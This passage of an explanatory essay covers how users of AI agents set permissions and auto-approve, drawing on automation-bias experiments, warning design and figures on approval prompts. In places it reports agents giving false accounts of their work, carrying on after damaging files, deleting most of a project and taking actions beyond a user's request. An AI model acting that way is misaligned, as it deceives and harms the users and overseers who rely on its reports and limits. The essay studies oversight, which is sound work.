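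Sometimes a company cannot warn early, because only widespread use reveals the danger. Vioxx, a painkiller that raised the risk of heart attacks, was on sale for almost three years before the FDA added its warning. If an agent's maker discovers a danger that late, a notice that works for new users may not be enough for established ones. Barron and colleagues suggest that a late warning may have to be more thorough or prominent to have the same effect as an early one, although they did not test this. They also cite a study in which an interactive video about sexually transmitted diseases changed teenage girls' behaviour more than a book with the same information. The video paused repeatedly for viewers to say what they would do. A late notice might likewise work better if Ana had to specify which of her folders the agent may delete from than if she could only dismiss it.

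A warning should state the risk over the period for which the user is deciding, because people misjudge a risk when it is described over a different period from the one they have in mind. "One action in 1,000 goes seriously wrong" sounds remote, but at Ana's rate of 100 actions a month it means a 70% chance of at least one serious failure within a year. Newell similarly recommends describing floods and fires by the number of events in a stated period, because people may think "one in 100 years" guarantees 99 years without one. He based that advice on the result that later failed to replicate, but the arithmetic behind it does not depend on that result.

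The same figure can also be stated as a success rate or a failure rate. Newall, Walasek and colleagues (2022) compare two labels for gambling machines, one showing the share of stakes a machine pays back and the other the share it keeps. They argue that the second label helps players choose well and the first hinders them, though either number can be worked out from the other. By analogy, a settings page that told Ana "99.9% of actions complete without a serious problem" would be accurate but not much use to her. The page should also be short, since Hertwig and Wulff report that descriptions influence people less as the task they describe becomes more complex. If the company gives examples of past failures, results from the simulated villages suggest choosing ones that resemble the user's own situation. A small shop that lost its customer list would probably mean more to Ana than a bank that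 lost a server.

The timing of a warning may also affect who should bear the loss. Drug companies sued over side effects often reply that the label was correct. Barron and colleagues answer that some people who take a risk after a late warning would have declined it after an early one, and they ask whether the company should stay partly responsible for what happens to them. The same question would arise if an agent's maker knew about a type of failure in March, told its users in June, and pointed to that notice when one of them lost her data in July.

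## Training that lets users meet failures before they matter

The company could let Ana see her agent fail before a real accident happens. It could give her a copy of the shop's files, have the agent make a few planned mistakes there, and show her which ones she missed. Psychologists who study control rooms have tested this kind of training for about twenty years. People who have encountered a failure in training are much better at catching later failures of the same kind, but not of other kinds.

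### The spacecraft experiment

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) had engineering students look after the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. Five subsystems kept oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide, temperature and pressure within safe limits, and occasionally one broke down, for instance because a valve leaked. An automated aid then raised an alarm, named the fault and listed the repair steps for the student to carry out. Students could check the aid's work by clicking on a tank or flow meter to see its reading for ten seconds. They also had two small side tasks.

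On the first day, the students spent four hours learning to find and repair faults without the aid. On the second, they learned to use it, and the researchers warned them all that it could fail and told them to cross-check it. Half the students then practised on ten faults that the aid handled correctly. For the other half, the aid failed to report two of the ten. All the students wrote down the faults they saw, and after each practice unit the experimenter told them how many they had caught, so students who overlooked a failure soon found out.

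The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid missed the tenth and the thirteenth, gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth, and handled the rest correctly.

| Failure in the test | Type of error | Students who had only heard that the aid could fail | Students who had also met missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First missed alarm | Omission | 80% | 18.2% |
| Second missed alarm | Omission | 22.2% | 18.2% |
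| Wrong diagnosis | Commission | 74% across both groups | No group difference |

An *omission error* means missing a problem because the automation gave no alert. Among the students who were only warned that the aid could fail, four in five made this error the first time the aid missed an alarm, even though the warning came that same day. The students who had experienced staged failures also looked around more while the aid was silent, making 19 clicks a minute against 14. The staged failures seem to have reduced *complacency*, which psychologists define as checking an automated system less than its real reliability warrants.

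By the second missed alarm the gap had almost closed, because one real failure had taught the first group roughly what two staged ones had taught the second. The training therefore helped with only one event, the first real failure. That would be worth a great deal to Ana if her agent's first serious mistake deleted the customer list. It would be worth very little if the mistake put a clumsy sentence on the website, since she could learn from that at almost no cost. (The same reasoning favours granting permissions in stages.)

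The researchers recruited only 24 students and excluded one who had not followed instructions. The percentages for the first missed alarm correspond to 8 students out of 10 and 2 out of 11, which leaves out two of the remaining 23. Chance alone would produce such a large difference less than once in 100 experiments, but the true effect could be much smaller than 62 percentage points. It is also unclear how the training worked, because students who caught the first missed alarm had not been checking noticeably more than those who didn't.

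### Missed alarms and wrong advice

A *commission error* means following automated advice that is wrong. Students in the second group had gone through four missed alarms, two in training and two in the test, before the aid gave its wrong diagnosis. About three quarters of them still ordered the wrong repair, a similar share to the other students. Whichever training they had received, students who avoided the error had been checking 89% of the relevant readings from the start of the test, compared with 49% for those who made it.

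In a companion experiment from the same laboratory, also with 24 participants, the aid instead gave some false diagnoses during practice. According to Bahner and colleagues, students who had seen these errors later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been told that the aid could fail. But they did not look for faults any more often while the aid was silent.

Another experiment compared the two kinds of practice. Forty-five people trained for three and a half hours with an aid that was fully reliable, one that missed faults, or one that misdiagnosed them. A week later they worked in the simulator for three hours and met both kinds of failure. People who had trained with the aid that missed faults were very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis. Wrong diagnoses also led to many more errors than missed faults did.

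These people were sensible in one respect, because an aid with a faulty alarm may still give good diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues consider this ability to judge each function separately a precondition for well-placed trust, and they conclude that training should include a failure of every function.

For an AI agent, that list would be long. In auto mode, Ana would rely on the classifier to stop dangerous actions, which leaves her open to omission errors, and on the agent's own reports of what it had done, which leaves her open to commission errors. Lemkin learned an even narrower lesson than the students did, since he believed another false statement by the same agent after learning that it had invented reports. An agent uses one model for most of what it does, so a false report about a spreadsheet is probably some evidence about its emails too, and users may be wrong to treat the two as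 unrelated.

### How long people keep checking

A larger experiment examined whether the effect of a failure wears off. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested 88 students on a revised version of the spacecraft simulation. The aid now carried out the whole repair once the student confirmed its diagnosis, which makes it more like an AI agent with approval prompts. Half the students got a wrong diagnosis at the start. The aid was then right either 5 or 20 times in a row before it gave everyone a wrong diagnosis at the end.

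Of the 44 students who had never encountered a failure, 9 (20.4%) confirmed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 (4.5%) who had encountered one.

The early failure sharply reduced students' trust in the aid, and it took about 20 correct diagnoses for that trust to recover. Their checking did not fall back as their trust returned. Over two hours they looked at 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for students who had met no early failure. A company that surveyed Ana's trust after a training session might therefore think the lesson had worn off when she was still opening every file the agent edited. But these results cover only two hours, and even the experiment with 45 people waited only a week, while Ana might go a year without a serious failure.

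A longer run of correct diagnoses did not make students more careless. Among those who had never seen a failure, 6 of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and 3 of 22 did after twenty. This difference could easily be due to chance. The result fits Jones and colleagues' conclusion that people trust AI assistants from the start.

Checking did not always help, either. Of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis, six had skipped some of the readings they needed, but five had looked at all of them. When the researchers stopped the simulation and asked these five what they had seen, four could not report it correctly. Three of the four said the nitrogen flow had been normal, when it had been far too low. Only one student knew the readings contradicted the aid, and he could not clearly explain why he had followed the aid anyway.

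Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". In their first experiment, 11 of the 18 students who accepted a wrong diagnosis had looked at every necessary reading. Students who caught the error slowed down when a reading did not fit, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. Ana could also open every file her agent changed and still miss a wrong total. A good exercise would ask her to say what was wrong with a file, since a log of her opening it is little evidence that she would notice an error.

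*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself. Both problems affect experts as well as beginners.

Manzey worked on both the review and the experiments, and their findings are easier to reconcile than they appear. Practice with an aid that works properly only gives people a longer record without failures. The first group in the spacecraft experiment received instructions, and most of them missed the first silent fault. Meeting failures is a different treatment, and it made errors less common but did not eliminate them. The review also finds that complacency occurs when several tasks compete for a person's attention. This is a concern for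 Ana, who wants auto-approve so that she can do something else.

### Drivers who forgot what they had read

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set speed and slows it down when the car in front gets too close. Its sensors cannot handle every situation, so the driver sometimes has to take over. In *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, Beggiato and Krems (2013) examined how drivers' beliefs about such a system change as they use it. Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, describes the experiment in more detail.

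Fifty-one people drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times over six weeks. One group had read an accurate description of the system, another had read one that left out its problems, and the third had read about additional problems that never occurred. While driving, everyone also worked on a visual task, which they could do more slowly if they expected trouble on the road.

Drivers given the accurate description paid less attention to the visual task in difficult situations. Those given the idealised description learned to do so only after the system had failed once. Drivers in the third group tended to stop expecting the problems that never occurred, and were already less alert to them by the second drive.

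A written description helped these drivers, whereas telling the students in the spacecraft experiment that their aid could fail did little for them. One likely reason is that the accurate description explained which situations the system could not handle, and the drivers soon met those situations. The students had heard only that something might go wrong. If so, a company should tell Ana exactly which mistakes her agent makes. But she will seldom meet the rarest and most serious ones, so she is likely to forget them.

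Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues followed the same process on real roads in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*. According to the dissertation, 15 drivers read the owner's manual and then drove one route ten times within two months. Their learning and trust levelled off after the fifth drive, or about three and a half hours of driving. Limits they had read about but never encountered faded from memory, as in the simulator.

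Ana has used her agent for two months since reading its warnings, the same period as these drivers. If she has seen it misread an instruction, she may well remember that it sometimes does this but have forgotten that it can delete a folder. The dissertation recommends reminding drivers of a system's limits periodically, for example on the car's display. A staged failure could also remind Ana of her agent's limits, and it would be more vivid than a written warning.

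### Practising with probabilities

A staged failure can teach Ana what a deleted folder looks like, but she also needs to know how often to expect one. Practice with simulated outcomes may help. In *Sequentially Simulated Outcomes* (2011), Hogarth and Soyer asked people to solve seven well-known probability problems with and without a simulator that produced outcomes one after another. In a second experiment, people used the results of a statistical analysis to make investment decisions. After using the simulator, even those who knew little about statistics judged the probabilities accurately, and many preferred the simulator to a description.

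A simulation could teach users how often to expect false alarms. Suppose that one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and that a classifier blocks 99% of dangerous actions and 1% of harmless ones. In a simulation of 10,000 actions, users would see the classifier block about 10 dangerous actions and 100 harmless ones. A blocked action therefore has about a 9% chance of being dangerous, although users might have guessed 99%. A user who didn't know this might see nine false alarms in a row and switch off a classifier that was working as designed.

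In the working-paper version, *Experiencing Simulated Outcomes*, Soyer and Hogarth explain that people are remarkably efficient at registering how often things happen when they see them in sequence. The sampling experiments, in which people neglected rare events, need not contradict this, because participants saw only a dozen or so outcomes and a simulator can show thousands. Hogarth and Soyer distinguish *kind* experience, which represents a risk accurately, from *wicked* experience, which misleads. Ana's two quiet months are wicked experience of a rare failure, though nobody meant to deceive her.

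A simulator could show Ana a year of work, or 1,200 actions, each time she pressed a button. If her agent failed seriously once in 1,000 actions, about three in ten simulated years would pass without a serious failure, and about a third would contain two or more. She could also restart the simulator many times to see how often even a rather unreliable agent gets through its first two months without a failure.

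The company has to enter a failure rate into the simulation, and it may not have a good one. A simulation based on a guess could make the guess seem more reliable than it is. The company also wants to sell the product, so it would be tempted to choose a low rate. It could reduce both problems by letting Ana try several rates and see how much the simulated years differ.

### Teaching people where a language model fails

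*Onboarding* is the instruction and practice a user gets before or at the start of real use. For language models, researchers have tried teaching users a list of the model's weak points. In a study by Mozannar and colleagues, training made people more accurate when they classified images with an AI system's help, but not when a language model helped them answer exam questions. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why the training had not helped with the exam questions in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*.

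Stringham and colleagues use two measures to decide whether a weak point is worth teaching. *Coverage* is the share of all the model's errors that come from that type of task. The *error ratio* is the number of wrong answers on those tasks divided by the number of right ones. Suppose an agent made 40 mistakes on spreadsheet tasks, and 12 of them were in tax formulas, which it got right 18 times. Tax formulas would have a coverage of 12/40, or 30%, and an error ratio of 12/18, or 0.67. The researchers treated a ratio of 0.5 or more as worth teaching, which means the model gets at least one in three of those tasks wrong.

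On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5-turbo had five weak points that met this standard, and they accounted for 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a later model from the same company, had only one, which accounted for 11.2% of its errors. Both models are now old, and two are too few to show a trend, but better models may leave users fewer simple rules to learn. If Ana's agent fails seriously once in 1,000 actions, there may be no type of task on which it fails close to one time in three. The threshold would have to be much lower, as Stringham and colleagues accept for highly accurate models, and she would then have to remember to be careful with tasks that nearly always go well.

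The researchers also asked 20 people whether they would rely on the model for each of 20 questions. The participants then learned descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 became better at predicting when the model would fail. People without graduate training in computer science improved more than those with it (20 percentage points against 11), which is encouraging for users like Ana.

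But the participants got worse in four subjects. The share who judged correctly whether to rely on the model fell from 64% to 12% on questions about moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. They seem to have applied what they had learned to questions it did not fit. After a lesson on her agent's trouble with dates, Ana might check every date and stop checking the prices.

The experiment probably overstates the benefit of teaching. Everyone saw the same questions twice, and the experiment had no untaught group for comparison, so some people may have improved just by thinking about the questions again. The researchers recruited doctoral students and their friends as participants after most of the online workers in a pilot misunderstood the task or answered in bad faith.

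Stringham and colleagues also dispute the earlier study's measure of success. Someone can know that a model is likely to be wrong and still have no better answer, so learning its weak points won't necessarily raise their score. This criticism is fair and matters for permissions. Ana may be unable to write correct tax formulas herself, but if she knows that the agent is bad at them, she can keep approval prompts on for the accounts and ask her accountant.

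Written lessons also depend on people reading them. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, hid an instruction inside an AI system's explanation of its advice, and 87% of the participants shown the explanation failed to follow the instruction. The researchers admit they hid it too well. The AI had also agreed with each participant's first answer on that question, so participants had little reason to keep reading. Ana usually has little reason to read closely either, because the agent's work usually looks like what she asked for.

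### Whether seeing errors puts people off

Training with staged failures could do more harm than good if it scared people away from a useful tool. People often abandon simple algorithms after seeing them make even minor mistakes, and judge them more harshly than human advisers, a pattern called *algorithm aversion*. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested for a similar effect with generative AI.

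The 577 participants, all American adults, first watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and saw it fail at one, three or five of them. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and got the chance. Under this rule, people do best by bidding exactly what the chance is worth to them. The last column of the table shows 50 cents multiplied by the success rate participants had seen.

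| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Value of the chance at that success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

People who saw more errors bid less, but they did not overreact. Going from one failure to five reduced the value of the chance by 20 cents and the average bid by only 6 cents. Bids were below the tool's value in every group, and the gap was largest where the tool worked best. That looks like underuse, but participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted that they could do it well, and some people dislike gambling. Whether the tool had failed at easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference.

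Everyone in this experiment saw at least one failure, so we can't tell how much the first one discourages users, which is what a company would most want to know before showing Ana a failure. Many users would probably carry on, as most students did in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues after the assistant had got every answer wrong. Those who give up may be a bigger problem than we would expect from their number, because they wouldn't learn how well the agent normally works (the hot-stove effect).

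The dissertation on cruise control concludes that failures need not reduce trust if people know about them beforehand. Drivers who had read the accurate description trusted the system more with each drive, even though they met the same failures as everyone else. Among those who had read the idealised description, trust fell steadily and did not recover. Drivers who had read about problems that never occurred started with less trust, but theirs also grew. A company that worries about frightening its customers therefore gains little in the long run by keeping quiet about known failures.

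The training is meant to improve users' understanding of the system, not to reduce their trust in it. In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (2015), Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues found that drivers' understanding of the system affected how they reacted when it failed, while their trust in it did not. If the same is true of AI agents, Ana could keep a high opinion of her agent as long as she knew where to look for its mistakes.

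### Realistic failures at unrealistic rates

Staged failures have to be far more common than real ones. If Ana's agent fails seriously once in 1,000 actions, a practice session of 20 actions would have a 98% chance of containing no serious failure, so the company would have to stage some. With two staged failures, she would see the agent fail in one action out of ten, which is 100 times the real rate.

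If she added the session to her own record, she would have seen two failures in 220 actions, or one in 110. That is far above her break-even rate of one in 2,400, so she would turn down the setting even if the agent's true rate were one in 5,000, which would make the setting worth having.

The company can correct this by telling her that it planted the failures and giving her the real rate, if it knows one. It should probably wait until after the session, because the students in the spacecraft experiment knew that the aid might fail but not when, and some of the benefit may have come from being caught off guard. Ana could agree beforehand to a session that may contain planted mistakes, and be told afterwards which they were. Planting mistakes in her real files would be much harder to justify, because she might cancel a genuine order over a fake error.

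A session could also make her overconfident. If she catches both planted failures, she may conclude that she would catch any failure. But a planted failure has to show up within a few minutes, so it will tend to be easier to notice than a faulty formula that causes trouble months later. During the session she would also be looking for mistakes, with no supplier on the phone to distract her. And 18.2% of the students who had trained on missed alarms still overlooked the next one.

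With auto-approve on, Ana may not see a mistake until it is too late to prevent it, whereas the students could step in before a fault became dangerous and those in the larger experiment could refuse a repair. Recognising failures would still help her decide which actions should keep their prompts, but she might gain more from practising recovery. The company could have the agent delete a folder from the practice copy and then ask her to restore it. If Lemkin had tried Replit's rollback function once before he needed it, he would have known that the agent was wrong about his data. And if Ana had no backup, she would find out before turning auto-approve on.

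## How users set and change AI permissions in practice

Few users get training of this kind. Most find out how an agent behaves while using it for real work, and they change their risk settings as they go. The companies that make agents can observe this, and the two largest sets of figures come from Anthropic. They mostly describe people writing software with Claude Code, who use it far more than Ana uses her agent. (Anthropic puts the average at 20 hours a week.)

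### More auto-approve, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions behind them used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also stopped the agent more often while it was working. People with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

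Anthropic's main interpretation is that people learn a better way to supervise. A newcomer who approves every action can object by refusing a prompt, so she seldom needs to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something looks wrong. But the company also describes the gradual rise in auto-approve as a sign of growing trust, and trust may grow simply because users have noticed few failures. Ana's wish for auto-approve is a normal stage in learning a tool if people are learning to supervise, but it may be a step towards complacency if they are only becoming more trusting.

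The interruptions are consistent with both interpretations. Anthropic sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, the user had received enough help to continue alone. Many interruptions therefore had little to do with catching a failure. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input from them.

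Anthropic also plotted auto-approve and interruptions separately. The users who interrupt more may not be the ones who auto-approve. If 40 of 100 experienced users switched on auto-approve and never watched the screen, while the other 60 interrupted more often, both figures would rise.

Use of auto-approve could have risen with experience even if nobody changed their behaviour. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 newcomers always use auto-approve and 800 never do. If 500 of the 800 give up the product before their 750th session and all 200 stay, the share using auto-approve rises from 20% to 40%. Real users surely do change their settings, but people who quit after a bad failure would be missing from the later figures, as the hot-stove effect predicts. Those who remained were also unusual, because a new user needed about five sessions a day to reach 750 in the five months before Anthropic published.

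At the time, Claude Code asked for approval by default, so some of the rise may also come from people eventually changing a setting they had never liked.

Above all, nobody recorded which users had seen a failure before they changed their settings. Someone on her 750th session might have seen no failures, or a dozen that she decided to accept. Anthropic can link a person's requests across Claude Code sessions, so it could study this. It would need to mark the sessions in which users corrected or reversed the agent's work and look at which setting each person chose next.

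The closest evidence comes from an experiment with an imaginary assistant. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 American adults to decide which personal data the assistant could share with other services. In 5 of the 20 questions, the assistant also asked for data the task did not require. The share of people who never chose "always share" was 17.2% for the ordinary questions and 25.6% for those five. The share who never chose "never share" was 32% for the ordinary questions and 21.2% for those five.

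Only five questions contained mistakes, so people had fewer chances to choose "always share" in them, which may partly explain why they chose it less often there. It can't explain why they chose "never share" more often. Some of them evidently noticed that the assistant was asking for too much. But the comparison is between questions, so we can't tell whether a mistake made anyone more careful on the next ordinary request, which a change in a standing setting would require.

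### Saying yes to nearly every prompt

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of approval prompts, and suggested that many users click through by reflex. The percentage alone is weak evidence of this, because most prompts are for harmless commands. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of prompts.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts a job. This may be because plans are easier to judge than permission prompts, since a plan describes the work in terms the user cares about, while a prompt may show only a line of code. But users often reject a plan to ask for changes, and we expect them to do that more often than they refuse a routine command.

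Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to test whether people read approval prompts. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study, and partway through each session one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The classifier used in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts.

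Psychologists call this kind of fading response to a repeated signal *habituation*. After 50 harmless prompts in a row, the testers had seen no failures and seem to have assumed the next prompt would be harmless too. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic does not say how the firm chose when to show it. Some of the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

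The company was also justifying a new default when it published these results, so it had a reason to want human reviewers to look bad. The testers were not working on their own projects, so approving a dangerous command could not harm them. They knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Someone with a live customer database would probably read more carefully. But the testers were professionals, and the commands were clearly dangerous. People doing ordinary work could catch far more than 13.6% of dangerous commands and still approve most of them.

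Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, and flagged sessions are not typical, so the difference may not be due to the mode. But the manually approved sessions do show that serious harm can get past people who are answering prompts about their own work.

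These results change Ana's break-even failure rate for auto-approve, which was 1 in 2,400 if she would stop every failure when asked. If she would stop only 13.6% of failures, as the testers did, the rate becomes about 1 in 330. By the rule of three, she would need about 980 clean actions to support that rate, instead of 7,200. This is a weak argument for auto-approve, which breaks even at that rate only because she would stop so few failures when asked. At a failure rate of 1 in 330, she could expect three or four serious failures a year with auto-approve on and about three with it off. She may do better than the testers, since an email to a supplier is easier for her to judge than a shell command.

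### How people ration their attention

Software practitioners report much the same behaviour. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them, and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher, since not everyone will notice or admit this.

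One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but said "I stopped caring" after seeing similar requests over and over. Another complained of having to click something every ten seconds, which defeated the point of working faster. A third described having three hours to deliver a piece of work and reading nothing. They approved requests for different reasons (familiarity, irritation and a deadline), but their approvals would look the same in a log.

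In the survey, 77% of respondents said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. Focusing on these requests is a sensible use of limited attention, but it works only if dangerous requests look dangerous. A prompt to run a Python setup file looks routine, even though the file could contain any instructions.

Salerno and colleagues also found support for both interpretations of Anthropic's earlier figures. Of the people surveyed, 69% said they interrupted or redirected agents, while 40% let them run with little monitoring. About 32% paid less attention once an agent had performed reliably several times. One interviewee had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents, so secondhand accounts can still have some effect on regular users.

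All this depends on people reporting their own behaviour accurately. The researchers recruited volunteers through professional contacts and social media, and people with strong views about permissions may have been more likely to take part.

### Settings that outlast their purpose

People who tire of prompts can also stop them from appearing. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules allow more than they seem to. A rule that allows Python, for example, allows anything a Python program can do, including deleting files. Anthropic put the share of users with such rules at 43%, and another 5% allowed every shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which has almost no checks. Someone who allows Python probably just wants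 the prompts about it to stop, though she may be willing to let the agent delete her files.

Users' settings also depend on what products offer. Michael and Roesner compared five commercial agents and found that most offered either frequent prompts or automatic review that users could barely see or control. In ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, they could not approve actions in advance. In its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, they could not set permissions, and the agent opened Gmail freely although chat mode needed permission to do so. Codex, a coding agent from the same company, had a clear switch for automatic review, but it applied to every tool in the session. A user who wanted automatic review for file edits and a prompt before every email could not have both, so her setting would show only which available option she disliked least.

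Users also make very few decisions under automatic review. Cursor, which makes another coding agent, reports that its review mode interrupts the user in only about 7% of chats. This is pleasant for users, but it leaves almost no record of what they would have allowed.

Broad permission settings sometimes lead to harm. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on auto-approve, and in 31 the prompt had not made clear what the command would do, with some reports involving both. One person turned off Cursor's delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files. The protection stayed off after that job was done, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

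The 80 cases make up 28% of the reports, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode. This similarity doesn't show that auto-approve makes no difference, because the reports cover 13 products over two years and 83 of them describe a flaw with no demonstrated harm. Like the incident counts described earlier, the reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate for either setting.

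Hidden failures are probably missing from the collection too, because ordinary users can't report a failure they never notice. Where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user had noticed the harm, 83% had noticed immediately and 10% later. In the remaining cases the user never knew, and security researchers reported the failure. The share who notice immediately must therefore be lower in real use. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened, and in 11% it gave a false account of events. At least some data was permanently lost in 40% of the cases where the outcome was known.

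### People who do not write software

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 Americans who were not programmers supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for what the user had asked and 7 went beyond the request.

Participants worked under one of three arrangements. One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, an AI model let some actions through and passed the rest, including all seven extra actions, to the user. The third group set their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. The table shows how often people approved each extra action when the assistant asked.

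| Extra action | Approved every action themselves | AI model screened first | Wrote their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
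| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |

The people who wrote rules had the least protection. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two thirds of the extra actions the assistant asked about. That rate is high partly because anyone who had chosen "never" saw no prompt, so those who did see one were already more willing. But even counting the actions that rules blocked automatically, 60% of the extra actions went ahead in this group, compared with 40% among people who decided on each action by hand. Writing a rule may have made people feel they had already been careful, though the study did not test this.

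Users may welcome help they did not ask for, so not every extra action was a failure. Most people in every group, for example, were happy for the assistant to call the airport. It is more worrying that participants approved actions they had earlier ruled out. When asked about examples before the simulated day began, people in the rule-writing group said "never" to 56 of the extra actions that later reached them as prompts, yet they approved 24 of these. Some may have changed their minds when they saw the action in context, and others may have clicked without thinking. The two cannot be told apart in the record.

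Participants in all three groups said they felt very much in control, even though the amount of protection differed. If the company asked Ana whether she felt in control, her answer would therefore not show whether her prompts were protecting her.

Participants in this study risked no real money or data, which may have made them quicker to approve. The group that answered all 18 prompts spent about eight seconds on each, on average. The session took around 11 minutes, so the study cannot show what happens after two months.

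The members of the public whom Wu and colleagues recruited were also generous with permissions, and 97% of them shared something the task did not require. When they wrongly believed that the data the assistant asked for was necessary, they agreed to share it 78% of the time. But they were more careful when more was at stake, choosing "always share" for 56% of requests about entertainment and 22% of requests about finance. People without technical training can evidently tell a serious category of risk from a minor one, even if they can't tell whether a particular request is justified. A setting that treats Ana's accounts differently from her web pages would therefore suit them better than a long series of prompts.

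### What an approval shows about a user's wishes

An approval shows that the user wanted the task to continue and did not see a strong enough reason to stop it. It may also show that she considered and accepted the action, but only if she read the prompt and understood what would happen. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences, because users may approve out of fatigue or pressure to deliver.

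This warning matters for systems that learn to answer prompts on a user's behalf. Wu and colleagues built one that predicted their participants' data-sharing choices with 85% accuracy. It could save people many clicks, but the choices it predicts often included sharing data that the task did not need. A similar system trained on Ana's record would approve everything, because she always has. At the 3% refusal rate in Claude Code, she would have refused about six of her 200 prompts. She may have refused none because her agent proposed nothing objectionable, or because she stopped reading the prompts in the second week, and the company can't tell which from its log.

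Refusals are rarer and so more informative, but they can be ambiguous too. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex while it was fixing a bug. Codex eventually stopped asking and tried another approach, and the interviewee could not tell whether it respected the limits the refusals were meant to set. A refusal could mean "don't use that command" or "don't do this at all", and Salerno and colleagues recommend that products let users say which they mean.

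Passi and Singh (2026) studied scientists in a computational biology laboratory and argued in *The Oversight Fallacy* that approval prompts only appear to provide supervision unless users know what an agent can do, can see what it is doing, and can change its course in time. They add that a very reliable agent may be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because users become complacent. This part of the argument relies more on reasoning than on observation, because the scientists mostly examined agents' work afterwards instead of answering prompts. However, it fits the results from Anthropic's testers and describes Ana's position after 200 approvals well.

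An approval would mean more if the user could see the result before giving it. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user has reviewed them. It asks for immediate approval only for sensitive access, such as reading a password file, because nobody can undo that later. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same rate as without the file system, and users had fewer decisions to make. Ana would learn more from a list showing 14 changed prices and one deleted file than from the command that produced them. She would still have to read the list, and the file system could not recall an email the agent had already sent.

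Ana's request to turn on auto-approve is better evidence of her wishes than any of her 200 approvals, because she thought of it herself and nothing was waiting for her answer. It shows she wants fewer interruptions, but neither the request nor her approvals show which losses she would accept in return.

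## Whether to respect or discount an inexperienced user's choice

Ana has asked for auto-approve. The company can't tell from her record which losses she would accept, but it must still decide how much weight to give her request. Philosophers have long debated the more general question of when anyone may overrule an adult's choice for her own good.

### Mill on risks to oneself

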